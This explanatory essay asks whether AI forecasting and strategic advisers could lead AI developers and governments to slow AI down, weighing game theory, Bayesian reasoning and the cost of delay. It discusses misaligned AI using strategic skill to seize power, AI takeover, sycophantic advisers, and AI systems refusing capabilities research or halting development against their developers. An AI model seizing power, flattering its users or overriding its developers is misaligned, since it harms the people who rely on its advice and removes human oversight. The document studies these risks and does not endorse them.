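# Would better AI advice lead governments and developers to slow AI down?

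## The proposal and the six things it needs

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete to be first. Many researchers, including some at these companies, worry that much more capable systems could escape human control or give their owners unchecked power. One response is voluntary slowdown, or restraint, in which a developer or government chooses to build more capable AI later or more slowly than it could, alone or by agreement with others. Some people who want restraint think AI systems could help bring it about.

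In this proposal, AI systems become good at forecasting, analysing risk and advising on strategy. The people who decide how fast AI advances consult these systems, see the danger more clearly than they would have unaided, and therefore choose to slow down. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) explicitly states the belief behind this proposal, which is that hardly anyone in power wants a catastrophe, so most of the danger comes from mistakes.

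Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, makes the idea part of a larger plan in *AI for AI safety*. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI systems speed up the research that produces still better AI systems. In the other, people use safe AI systems for safety work, which includes estimating how risky the next step is and holding off when it is too risky. Carlsmith expects AI forecasts and advice to promote "individual caution", because developers would better understand what would happen if they built or released a given system.

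Wei Dai's *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach* (2026) relies more on the AI's own judgement. An AI system with enough strategic skill might conclude that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous for now, and might then persuade or help people to pause. Others had suggested that AI systems should refuse to do self-improvement research, but under Wei Dai's plan people still make the decision. He warns that the plan assumes the systems share human aims, since strategic skill would otherwise help them seize power.

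### Knowing, advising and agreeing

Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true, such as forecasters, fact-checkers and risk analysts. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* sketches a few. One answers questions with probabilities as good as those of a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record at predicting events. Another lays out what might follow from a choice, and a third analyses public information to show what political actors are doing. One can score some of these tools' answers against a ground truth, an independent fact that shows whether the answer was right. With enough scored answers, one can also measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability happen.

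Strategic advice goes further than a forecast by recommending what an actor should do, given its aims and what others are likely to do. An AI adviser is any AI system that a person or institution consults for such advice. For example, "There is a 20% chance that this model could run a research programme unaided" is a forecast, while "Do not train it" is advice, which depends on how much the client values the benefits of going ahead and on how its rivals would respond. Forethought distinguishes AI that helps people understand the world, including through forecasting and geopolitical strategy, from AI that helps them build things, such as code or better AI. Building things usually brings quicker and clearer feedback, allows more exact mathematics, and involves less politics. If that is right, AI systems may well excel at engineering some time before they can give sound strategic advice.

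A good report does not guarantee sensemaking, the process by which a group forms a shared picture of its situation. In a comment on Forethought's sketches, a reader with experience of scenario planning objected that much of the value of such exercises comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together. If a machine does the exercise, senior officials may lose the habit of doing this. *AI for epistemics* similarly suggests that most of the collective task may be motivating people to try to understand things accurately at all. A company can act on a report that only its chief executive believes, but an agreement between several parties probably needs wider belief, perhaps even common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

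Tools that help parties make and keep agreements are a related subject. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists automated negotiators and treaty verification separately from epistemic tools, and treats going slowly enough with AI as a coordination problem. So even supporters of the proposal think a joint slowdown takes more than seeing the danger.

### Who would have to choose

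*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists important decisions inside AI developers: approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of AI agents. It reports that people still make these decisions, typically chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. An AI adviser in a company would have to convince these people.

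A government can bind every company on its territory at once, so that no company has to fear losing the market to a domestic competitor by holding back. The proposal is meant to influence the government's choice to do this. In *The Closing Window* (2026), the option to restrain AI means that major governments would still have the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks. Better advice can lead governments to that belief, but the capacity has to come from somewhere else.

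Restraint also depends on rivals, whether other companies or other states. In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes restraint that one actor can manage alone from restraint that several undertake together. A developer with a lead can "burn" it by spending the extra months on safety without falling behind. A developer without a lead can drop out of the race, but the companies that stay in still pose the same risk. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within a country than between countries, where no body does what a national government does at home. He treats the United States and China as the most important pair.

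### Why the timing matters

If AI advanced at a steady pace, leaders could take advice, watch what happened and correct course. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that design better AI systems, would leave them too little time to do this. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) have in mind years of progress compressed into months or less. The group includes academics and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

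The mechanism is a loop in which AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to it again. Improvements in software can feed back almost at once, while new chips and factories take years. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

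Several things could limit this acceleration. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Researchers summarise the first with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if *r* equals 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Those conditions may well not hold. The estimates rest on limited data, and if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the available evidence suggests that software alone could not set off an explosion.

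It is also unclear how long leaders have. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028. Pistillo and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that its models "lead" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026.

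Advice that arrives during an intelligence explosion may come too late for a legislature to use, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare beforehand. The people the advice is meant for may also stop making the decisions. Pistillo and colleagues expect developers to start handing the approval of big decisions to AI agents as well. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve human decisions but still too weak to overpower humanity. He is unsure whether it will happen or last.

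### Two games

Whether better advice leads to restraint also depends on what each side wants once it understands the situation. Suppose two developers or two countries, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's ranking of the outcome and the second is B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer that neither race:

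| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

A stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Holding back is best if the other side holds back, and racing is best if it races:

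| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here both outcomes on the diagonal are stable. If both hold back, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both race.

The tables differ only in how a player ranks racing alone against mutual restraint. A leader who thinks the winner will control the future ranks racing alone first, while one who is convinced that the winner's own system might well kill everyone ranks it second. Accurate risk analysis could in principle move a player from the first table to the second, and this may be its most useful effect. It would not settle the matter, though, because if the numbers are amounts rather than ranks, A does better by holding back only if the chance that B also holds back is above one half.

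Carlsmith argues that a race to build advanced AI could easily be a stag hunt, because a catastrophe would be so bad, and that a country that assumes its rival will race can make the assumption come true. But he also describes a player who does not believe in the danger at all. Neither table fits this player, who races whatever the other side does and would not want an agreement. Better advice would first have to convince this player that the danger is real.

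### Six conditions and an imagined case

For better advice to end in a slowdown, six things have to hold:

1. The analysis is accurate.
2. It favours restraint.
3. Those who decide can tell that it is good.
4. It reaches them unbent.
5. They act on it against their incentives.
6. Their rivals do likewise.

Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* relies on a shorter chain of steps, in which advisers with reliable, shared methods for finding the truth identify the danger and humanity coordinates its response. The list of six makes it easier to see where the proposal could fail.

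Suppose a country requires a permit for any training run above a set amount of computing power. (*The Closing Window* considers an international regime based on such thresholds.) A developer applies to train a model using ten times as much computing power as its last one, and hopes the new model will do most of the company's research. The minister asks an AI adviser whether to grant the permit.

The adviser has to estimate how likely the new model is to set off an intelligence explosion. An honest estimate today would be a wide range, because no one knows much about *r* or how much computing power experiments will need. Suppose the adviser settles on 15%, and that this is about right.

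The minister may still be right to grant the permit. Delay postpones any good the model would do, including in medical research, and the developer might move its training run abroad. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, thinks that a decision to pause or resume should weigh the safety gained from further delay against its downsides. Depending on the facts, the right advice could be to wait a year until better monitoring is in place, or to grant the permit now with conditions.

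Suppose the adviser recommends the year's wait. The developer then submits its own AI-generated analysis, which puts the risk at 1%. The minister is not an expert and has no record of past intelligence explosions to consult. Forethought concedes that there is no ground truth to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead. It suggests finding out which kinds of reasoning do well in forecasts of one to twelve months and applying the lessons to longer ones. Those lessons may carry over, but an intelligence explosion is very different from an ordinary forecasting question.

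It also matters who built the adviser. In *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion*, Goldhaber warns that developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems express about AI development, and the applicant may have supplied the adviser's underlying model. He also worries about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A minister who lets slip that she wants to say yes may receive a less critical report, though her own staff could soften a two-page summary in the same way.

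Even if the minister reads the full report and believes it, she still faces pressure because the company has promised jobs, the treasury is counting on the tax, and an election is eight months away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends linking forecasts to decisions in advance, through triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. It adds that planning informed by forecasts rarely happens without direction from senior levels. If her predecessor had written a trigger into the permit rules two years earlier, the minister would have less to decide under pressure.

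A rival government has received a similar application in the same month. Its AI adviser may come from a different developer and give less weight to risk. Goldhaber fears this fragmentation, in which some groups listen to cautious models while others race ahead, and he says it would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival grants its permit, the first country gains little from waiting a year except some time for its own safety work. The minister can foresee this, so what she does with the advice depends partly on what she expects the rival to do.

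If each of the six conditions had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all six would hold about 26% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, and it is too low for an actor with a lead. A developer a year ahead of everyone else can spend that year on safety whether or not its rivals follow, so it needs only the first five conditions while the lead lasts. Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

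## The case that better advice would lead to restraint

### Unforced errors

Lukas Finnveden makes the simplest case for the proposal in the 2024 essay that Forethought published. He attributes most of the danger to mistakes he calls "unforced errors". His main example is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Many powerful people who do not want a takeover underestimate how likely it is. Finnveden's estimate of the chance of takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. He thinks most of the risk of human extinction comes from similar mistakes, and he strongly suspects that the many powerful people who do not want extinction could stop the few who do from causing it.

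This is one person's judgement, but it implies that in more than half of the takeovers he can imagine, people would have prevented the disaster if they had understood what was coming. Slowing down need not account for all of these cases, since a company that understood the risk might test its models harder or spend more on safety research without changing its pace. *Project ideas*, an earlier essay by Finnveden, adds that AI could help design treaties and monitoring systems. Restraint is the natural choice when people learn that the next step is dangerous and that the safety work for it is not ready.

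Many human experts already warn about AI without success, but AI advisers could have some advantages over them. Finnveden thinks people could trust an AI system's honesty far more than they usually trust one another's, though this may take a lot of progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). Investigation would also take much less effort with AI. Society can already agree on some questions when the evidence is overwhelming, and he thinks AI could produce equally strong evidence on much harder questions. Researchers can also control what an AI system has seen, so they can test its methods by hiding an answer from it and checking whether the methods find it.

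An adviser of this kind might read every study of the returns to research effort, rerun the calculations and show the minister with the permit application which assumption accounts for the difference between the 15% estimate and the developer's 1%. A human team could do the same, but probably not before her deadline. In a later essay, Forethought hopes that AI will help decision-makers keep up as events become faster and more complicated.

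These tools can help only if people use them, and the precedent is discouraging, since human forecasting has never become a normal part of how institutions make decisions. Finnveden guesses that this is because good forecasting habits, though useful, do not let an outsider beat experienced professionals, and professions are slow to change their habits. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because developers already score AI systems with numbers, and because AI will eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that people will have strong reasons to switch.

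He also argues for starting early. Nobody yet knows which side of many controversies AI analysis will support, so people on both sides can agree to take it seriously. Once people know the conclusions, those who dislike them have a reason to deny that the method works. One of his suggestions is a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to advise on policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office. The US Congress created that office in the 1970s to depend less on budget figures from the executive branch. In a survey that Finnveden cites, more than 30 economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts about both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. That reputation took time to build, which is another reason to begin before the advice is urgently needed.

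### Which capability comes first

Advice on whether to start an intelligence explosion is useful only if it comes before the explosion starts. Finnveden says one of the best arguments against working on such questions today is that more capable AI will make the work easy later. He replies that AI may become able to cause a problem before it can analyse it, because current training methods depend heavily on feedback, which is scarcer for policy analysis than for engineering.

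Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought in March 2025, argue that people can change the order in which AI applications arrive. They expect the market to produce most valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible, so nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. But investors and engineers have not yet taken up all the opportunities AI offers. Extra effort might bring a fashionable product forward by only weeks or months, but it might bring a tool that few customers would pay for forward by many months or even years. A tool that advises its buyers to slow down may well be one that few would pay for.

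When AI is improving quickly, a few months can separate very different levels of capability. For example, AI systems might become able to do most AI research two years from now, and to give sound strategic advice three months after that. A project that brought the advice forward by four months would then make it available one month before the danger from automated AI research. The same four months would hardly matter if the two abilities were ten years apart.

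Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend fairly ordinary methods. People could collect examples of bad decisions and use them to train systems to catch similar ones. They could write tests for tasks like negotiation, since developers tend to improve what they can measure. They could also build scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, and make sure that important institutions are ready to adopt the resulting systems. Persuading companies and governments to set aside computing power for these tools would become more valuable over time, because once AI systems do most of the research, which applications improve will depend largely on what people choose to run on the available chips.

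A small group can often speed up the development of a useful tool without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require broad agreement, because any developer who refuses can carry on. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see this as a major attraction of building such tools. They suggest that perhaps 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already focus on them. But a charity that builds an excellent risk-analysis tool still needs someone such as a chief executive to consult it and then delay a product.

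Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives some evidence on the order in which these abilities are arriving. The company regularly asks its Claude models to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 its model sped the program up about threefold, and by April 2026 a newer model sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

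Judgement improved more slowly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and had its models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. These results fit the worry that AI will become good at building things before it becomes good at deciding what to build. But they come from a company's own tests with its own model as judge, and choosing the next step in a research session is very different from advising a government.

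### Three premises and a conditional conclusion

Ben Goldhaber sets out the steps more formally than the others. Goldhaber begins with three premises:

1. People turn to AI systems for advice and trust them.
2. The advisers deserve this trust, because they consistently use reliable methods for finding the truth and avoid deceiving themselves.
3. The advisers share enough common ground in how they reason that different advisers, and the people who use them, can trust one another's conclusions.

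He concludes that such advisers would warn people against an intelligence explosion if and only if it really is dangerous, and that humanity could then act together on the warning.

Each premise rules out a different failure. People ignore an adviser they do not trust, and an adviser they wrongly trust can mislead all of them at once. If advisers reason in incompatible ways, each government has grounds to dismiss its rival's analysis as biased or as a trick. Goldhaber wonders whether good reasoning would automatically be shared. He cites Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions about probability cannot keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge. Real advisers will not be perfectly rational, so he keeps the third premise separate.

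The "only if" in his conclusion is essential to why anyone should listen. Take an official who thinks there is a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic. Her adviser is good but fallible, and would warn her in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and in 10% of the cases where it is not. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 are dangerous and produce 90 warnings, while 900 are safe and also produce 90. After a warning, she should therefore put the chance at 50%. If the developer had built the adviser to warn her whatever the facts were, she would hear 1,000 warnings in 1,000 situations and should stay at 10%. (The percentages are invented.)

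Goldhaber therefore rejects any plan to build advisers that advocate a particular policy. He thinks that if someone writes the answer in advance, people will lose their trust in the advisers and, with it, the ability to coordinate. He does not claim that wise advisers would favour halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone who already wants a slowdown has to accept the risk that the advisers will disagree, because an adviser that always agreed with its sponsors would not persuade anyone else.

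The premises alone do not show that good advice would lead to coordination. Goldhaber suggests this might happen through a sudden change in public opinion or through governments all taking good strategic advice. He also lists reasons for doubt, including that the advice is hard to check. Trustworthy advisers may take much longer to build than smarter ones, and officials who rely on advisers may gradually stop making the decisions themselves.

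### When the AI system sees the danger first

In 2026, Wei Dai proposed that strategically skilled AI systems help people bring about a pause. The proposal is for someone who is fairly confident about aligning AI systems of roughly human ability but worried about what comes after them. The systems might recognise that they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy for self-improvement to be safe.

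Dai had hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy, so that aligned systems could guide humanity through the whole transition. He now thinks this may be too hard. Strategy has some of the same problems, because there is little real-world feedback on grand plans and trainers have to rely on human opinions of them. But people have a clearer idea of what makes strategy good than of what makes philosophy good, and developers can start with smaller strategic problems, which are easier to train on, and work up to larger ones.

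In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, Dai gives two reasons to doubt the alternative, in which AI systems refuse to do research that makes AI more capable. The systems may not be good enough at strategy to see why they should refuse, like the many people who continue to work on AI capabilities. Refusing also means disobeying the developer, who could probably train the refusal away or prevent it with other controls. If a system only argues for a pause, its developer has less reason to treat that as a fault, but might still dislike the argument enough to train it away.

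Anthropic raises a related possibility for a future in which AI systems build their own successors. Models might discover new solutions to the alignment problem or, failing that, be "sufficiently wise to halt development". This is closer to refusal than to Dai's plan, because the models would do the halting. Anthropic also describes a much worse possibility, in which small faults in today's models grow with each generation until people lose control. The company says it is least certain about how this part of the future would turn out.

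Dai's own warning that misaligned systems would gain from the same competence is hard to dismiss, because the skills overlap so much. To help rival governments agree on a pause, an AI system would have to understand what each government wants, predict how it will react and find arguments that persuade it. A system trying to gain power would need all of these same abilities.

Finnveden's partial answer is that developers might align systems at one level of capability while still worrying about more powerful ones, and people could then ask the weaker system whether to build the stronger one. People might also rely on AI advice only where they can check parts of it themselves. Both conditions are plausible, but they limit what the adviser can do. Dai's argument depends on a system capable enough to work out how the world could pause, and such a system may already be too capable for its users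 to check.

### Where the supporters disagree

Finnveden puts AI companies and governments first. They are likely to have the most powerful models when AI becomes able to transform the economy, and he most wants their decisions to be well informed. He weakly favors improving the tools elsewhere before offering them to governments, because he expects working with governments to involve more friction. In his essay for Forethought, he also calls for opposition parties and other important groups to get strong tools at about the same time, so that they can check on one another. Goldhaber imagines advisers for almost everyone, because his argument depends on people knowing that others have heard the same advice. Dai's systems would work with whoever could help them bring about a pause, and he does not specify a client.

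Finnveden's approach could work inside a single company with a long lead, whereas Goldhaber's requires the same warning to reach many parties who believe one another's advisers. That is much harder to arrange but could produce a slowdown that outlasts one company's lead.

They also disagree about whether strategic competence will improve without special effort. Goldhaber has told Dai that he expects it to improve largely in step with general capability. He thinks shared trust will not come by default, because it takes validation, auditing and new institutions. Dai is more pessimistic about competence. In his view, AI is advancing rapidly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, while areas such as philosophy and long-term strategy fall behind. He complains that he cannot give an AI system a paper from an unfamiliar field and get a trustworthy opinion on whether the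 paper's conclusions are reasonable.

Anthropic gives some support to Goldhaber's view by suggesting that good research judgement may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. If judgement does develop by default, supporters of the proposal should spend their money on auditors and institutions. If Dai is right, they first need better ways to train judgement, and the dangerous capabilities may arrive before they find them.

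Dai also doubts that anyone can teach AI systems good judgement without making them more capable in general. He raised the problem in a public exchange with Goldhaber. Current AI systems need far more data than people do to learn something, so developers train them on enormous amounts of it. That works for games and coding, but nobody has millions of examples of successful grand strategy. One solution would be AI that learns from as few examples as a person does, but this would be a major advance in capability and could bring the danger closer. Dai asked how people working on good reasoning could be sure they would not succeed before researchers were ready in areas such as alignment.

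Goldhaber agreed that progress would require either that kind of advance or a way around it. People could invest heavily in collecting examples of good reasoning about messy questions and feedback on such reasoning, although he had no ready examples of how to do this. They could also build elaborate systems around existing models, such as structured debates between them, but he thinks this is less likely to improve the underlying models directly.

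Finnveden similarly favours drawing out abilities that models already have but do not reliably use on request. A misaligned system could use such hidden abilities in a takeover, so he would rather people learned to see and use them than added more. He admits that the same methods would speed up AI research, and therefore recommends applying them to forecasting and not to coding. He also expects that developers could build dangerous models by fairly simply enlarging and adjusting existing ones, in which case better reasoning tools would not bring the danger much closer. These measures reduce Dai's problem, but a good method for getting careful analysis out of a model would probably also interest researchers at AI companies.

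### An especially political problem

Carlsmith supports using AI to help with restraint but expects less from this than from using AI for safety research. A company with a million AI researchers can put them to work on alignment, and the quality of their results will not depend on a legislature's approval. Carlsmith calls restraint "an especially political problem" because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. He therefore thinks large amounts of AI labour would plausibly advance restraint less easily than safety research, even when the labour is available and safe to use.

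Carlsmith thinks the most important thing restraint lacks is widespread political will. He thinks that could change as evidence of particular dangers accumulates and AI affects more people's lives directly. Good analysis could help people interpret what they see, but he treats it as only one of several causes. AI labour could also give more options to governments that already want to act, for example by helping them monitor compliance with an agreement. He thinks AI labour may play an important role in making restraint more realistic, and that it at least makes the outcome harder to predict from today's politics.

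## The objection that accurate analysis may not favour slowing down

An honest analyst may conclude that the next step in AI poses little danger, or that waiting would do more harm than it prevents. Carlsmith warns his fellow supporters of restraint that, as people learn more, the balance could tip against slowing down even while a significant risk of losing control remains. Anyone who hopes that better advice will produce restraint is therefore predicting what the advice will be, and people have a limited ability to predict what they themselves will conclude once they know more.

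### Why no one can expect to be persuaded

The same official starts at 10%. Her adviser is right nine times in ten, whether the danger is real or not. Out of 1,000 such situations, 180 bring a warning, which raises her estimate to 50%. The other 820 bring no warning. Only 10 of those are dangerous, so her estimate falls to about 1.2%. Weighted by how often each happens, her later estimates average 10%, which is where she started.

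This is true of any evidence, provided the person reasons consistently. If the official expected the report to leave her estimate at 20% on average, she would already have reason to think the chance was 20%. She can expect to learn something, and she knows a warning would change her mind a lot, but she cannot expect the report to make her more worried on average. Most likely it will reassure her slightly, with a smaller chance that it will alarm her a great deal.

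Expectations about other people work differently. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a theorem about two people, Anne and Bob, who start with different estimates. Under fairly standard conditions, Anne expects better evidence to bring Bob's estimate closer to the one she holds now. Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%. She expects the official's adviser to give a warning 58% of the time, so she expects the official's estimate to rise from 10% to about 30% on average. An executive who puts the chance at 2% expects a warning only about 12% of the time, and expects the official's estimate to fall to about 7%. Both have a reason to pay for the same adviser, though they expect opposite results from it. (These figures assume that everyone agrees on how often the adviser is wrong.)

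In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden estimates how much well-calibrated beliefs would lower the chance of an AI takeover. This estimate is a prediction about other people. Because he takes the danger seriously, he expects good evidence to bring others closer to his view. Someone who thinks the danger is small will expect good evidence to make others less worried. Finnveden's argument is consistent, but it gives a doubter no separate reason to believe that accurate analysis will favour restraint.

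### What the advice is worth

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An actor must choose whether to rush or slow down without knowing whether it is in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Slowing down removes three quarters of the risk, but it postpones benefits worth as much to the actor as a 5-percentage-point cut in the probability of catastrophe.

| | High-risk world | Low-risk world |
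|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if it rushes | 40% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it slows | 10% | 0.25% |
| Points of risk that slowing removes | 30 | 0.75 |
| Cost of slowing, in points | 5 | 5 |

An actor that gives the high-risk world a 20% chance expects slowing down to remove 6.6 points of risk (20% of 30 plus 80% of 0.75). This is more than the 5 points it loses by slowing, so it slows down without any advice and expects a net gain of 1.6 points. If a perfect adviser told it which world it was in, it would slow down only in the high-risk world, one time in five, for a net gain of 25 points. Its expected net gain would rise to 5 points (20% of 25).

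An actor that sees a 10% chance of being in the high-risk world expects slowing down to reduce risk by only about 3.7 percentage points, so it rushes. With perfect advice, it slows down only when it is in the high-risk world, which is one time in ten.

| Chance given to the high-risk world | Without advice | With perfect advice | Expected net gain | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Slows | Slows one time in five | Rises from 1.6 to 5 points | Rises from 2.2% to 2.8% |
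| 10% | Rushes | Slows one time in ten | Rises from 0 to 2.5 points | Falls from 4.9% to 1.9% |

Better analysis leads the complacent actor to delay more and the cautious one to delay less, and both do better by their own standards. But the cautious actor accepts a slightly higher risk of catastrophe because its expected loss from delay falls from 5 points to 1. A campaigner who cared only about preventing catastrophe would prefer that the cautious actor never received the advice.

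Whether better analysis slows AI down overall therefore depends on what decision-makers are already inclined to do. The leading developers are competing to be first, so they look more like the second actor, which is already rushing. In the example, advice can only slow that actor down, because its only alternative is to go slower. But real developers can also speed up, and some may be holding back because they are unsure about the danger.

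The actor switches from rushing to slowing when it thinks the high-risk world is about 14.5% likely. That threshold depends heavily on how much the actor would lose by delaying. If the loss were only half a point, slowing would be worthwhile in both worlds, and no advice about the risk would change the decision. If the loss were more than 30 points, the actor would rush in both.

### What a year of delay costs

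Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, argues in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that long delays are harmful. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without treatment the patient will die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

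His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, so it does for any *x* below about 97%. This model leaves out the option of waiting until a launch is safer, and it treats one life of 1,400 years as worth 35 lives of 40 years.

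Bostrom's next model includes waiting. Each year of delay lowers the risk of the launch by a fixed fraction, while 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. Another year is worthwhile while the risk falls by more than roughly 2.5 points multiplied by the chance that a launch now would go well. If the risk is currently 20%, for example, it has to be falling by about 1.9 points a year. Bostrom's formula gives these best waiting times for a few starting points:

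| Risk of an immediate launch | Risk falls by 1% of its level each year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace.

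Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike risking their lives, and shorter if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer. People who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the powerful system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years at that point, and in some it is also worth going faster beforehand. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An AI adviser that accepted this reasoning might tell a minister to permit a training run today and prepare to hold back the finished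 system.

He also considers developers who do not know how dangerous their system is. They initially treat seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and run a new test each time their safety work has cut the remaining risk by a fifth. A riskier system is more likely to fail a test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing sometimes shortens the average wait and sometimes reduces the risk at launch, but it improves the expected outcome either way. As in the two-world example, good information can justify going ahead sooner.

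### Carlsmith's break-even

Carlsmith accepts the structure of this argument but thinks it allows for more delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and this risk, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about whether civilisation survives, and 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Carlsmith thinks safety research could quite easily lower the risk by this much each year for at least a few years if the risk starts out moderately high.

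He also thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is much too high, though he has not fully worked out why their figures differ. The likely reason is that Bostrom divides one by the 40 years people have left on average, which assumes everyone faces the same risk of death every year. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than his model implies. For a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from about eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but the best wait is still much longer than eight months.

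The two also disagree about whose interests count. Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations when the whole human future is at risk. Bostrom does not claim that his analysis settles the matter, and he explains in a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside which timing would minimise existential risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already weighed the danger of launching AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most tasks) against humanity's other existential risks. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

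This gives reason to doubt that accurate advice will produce restraint, because strategic advice depends on the client's aims. An adviser to a chief executive aged 70 and an adviser to a parliament could agree on every probability and still make opposite recommendations. At Carlsmith's rates, someone who counts only civilisation's survival loses about half a point from a five-year delay, and would slow down in either world of the two-world example. Someone who counts only the lives of people alive today loses nearly four points from the same delay, so would slow down only in the high-risk world.

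Carlsmith's figures also count against some arguments for restraint. He criticises advocates who favour slowing down even at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast safety research is reducing that risk. A 0.5% risk that falls by a tenth each year drops by only 0.05 percentage points in the first year, which is below his lowest break-even figure. For the same reason, he thinks it would be a mistake to insist on a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

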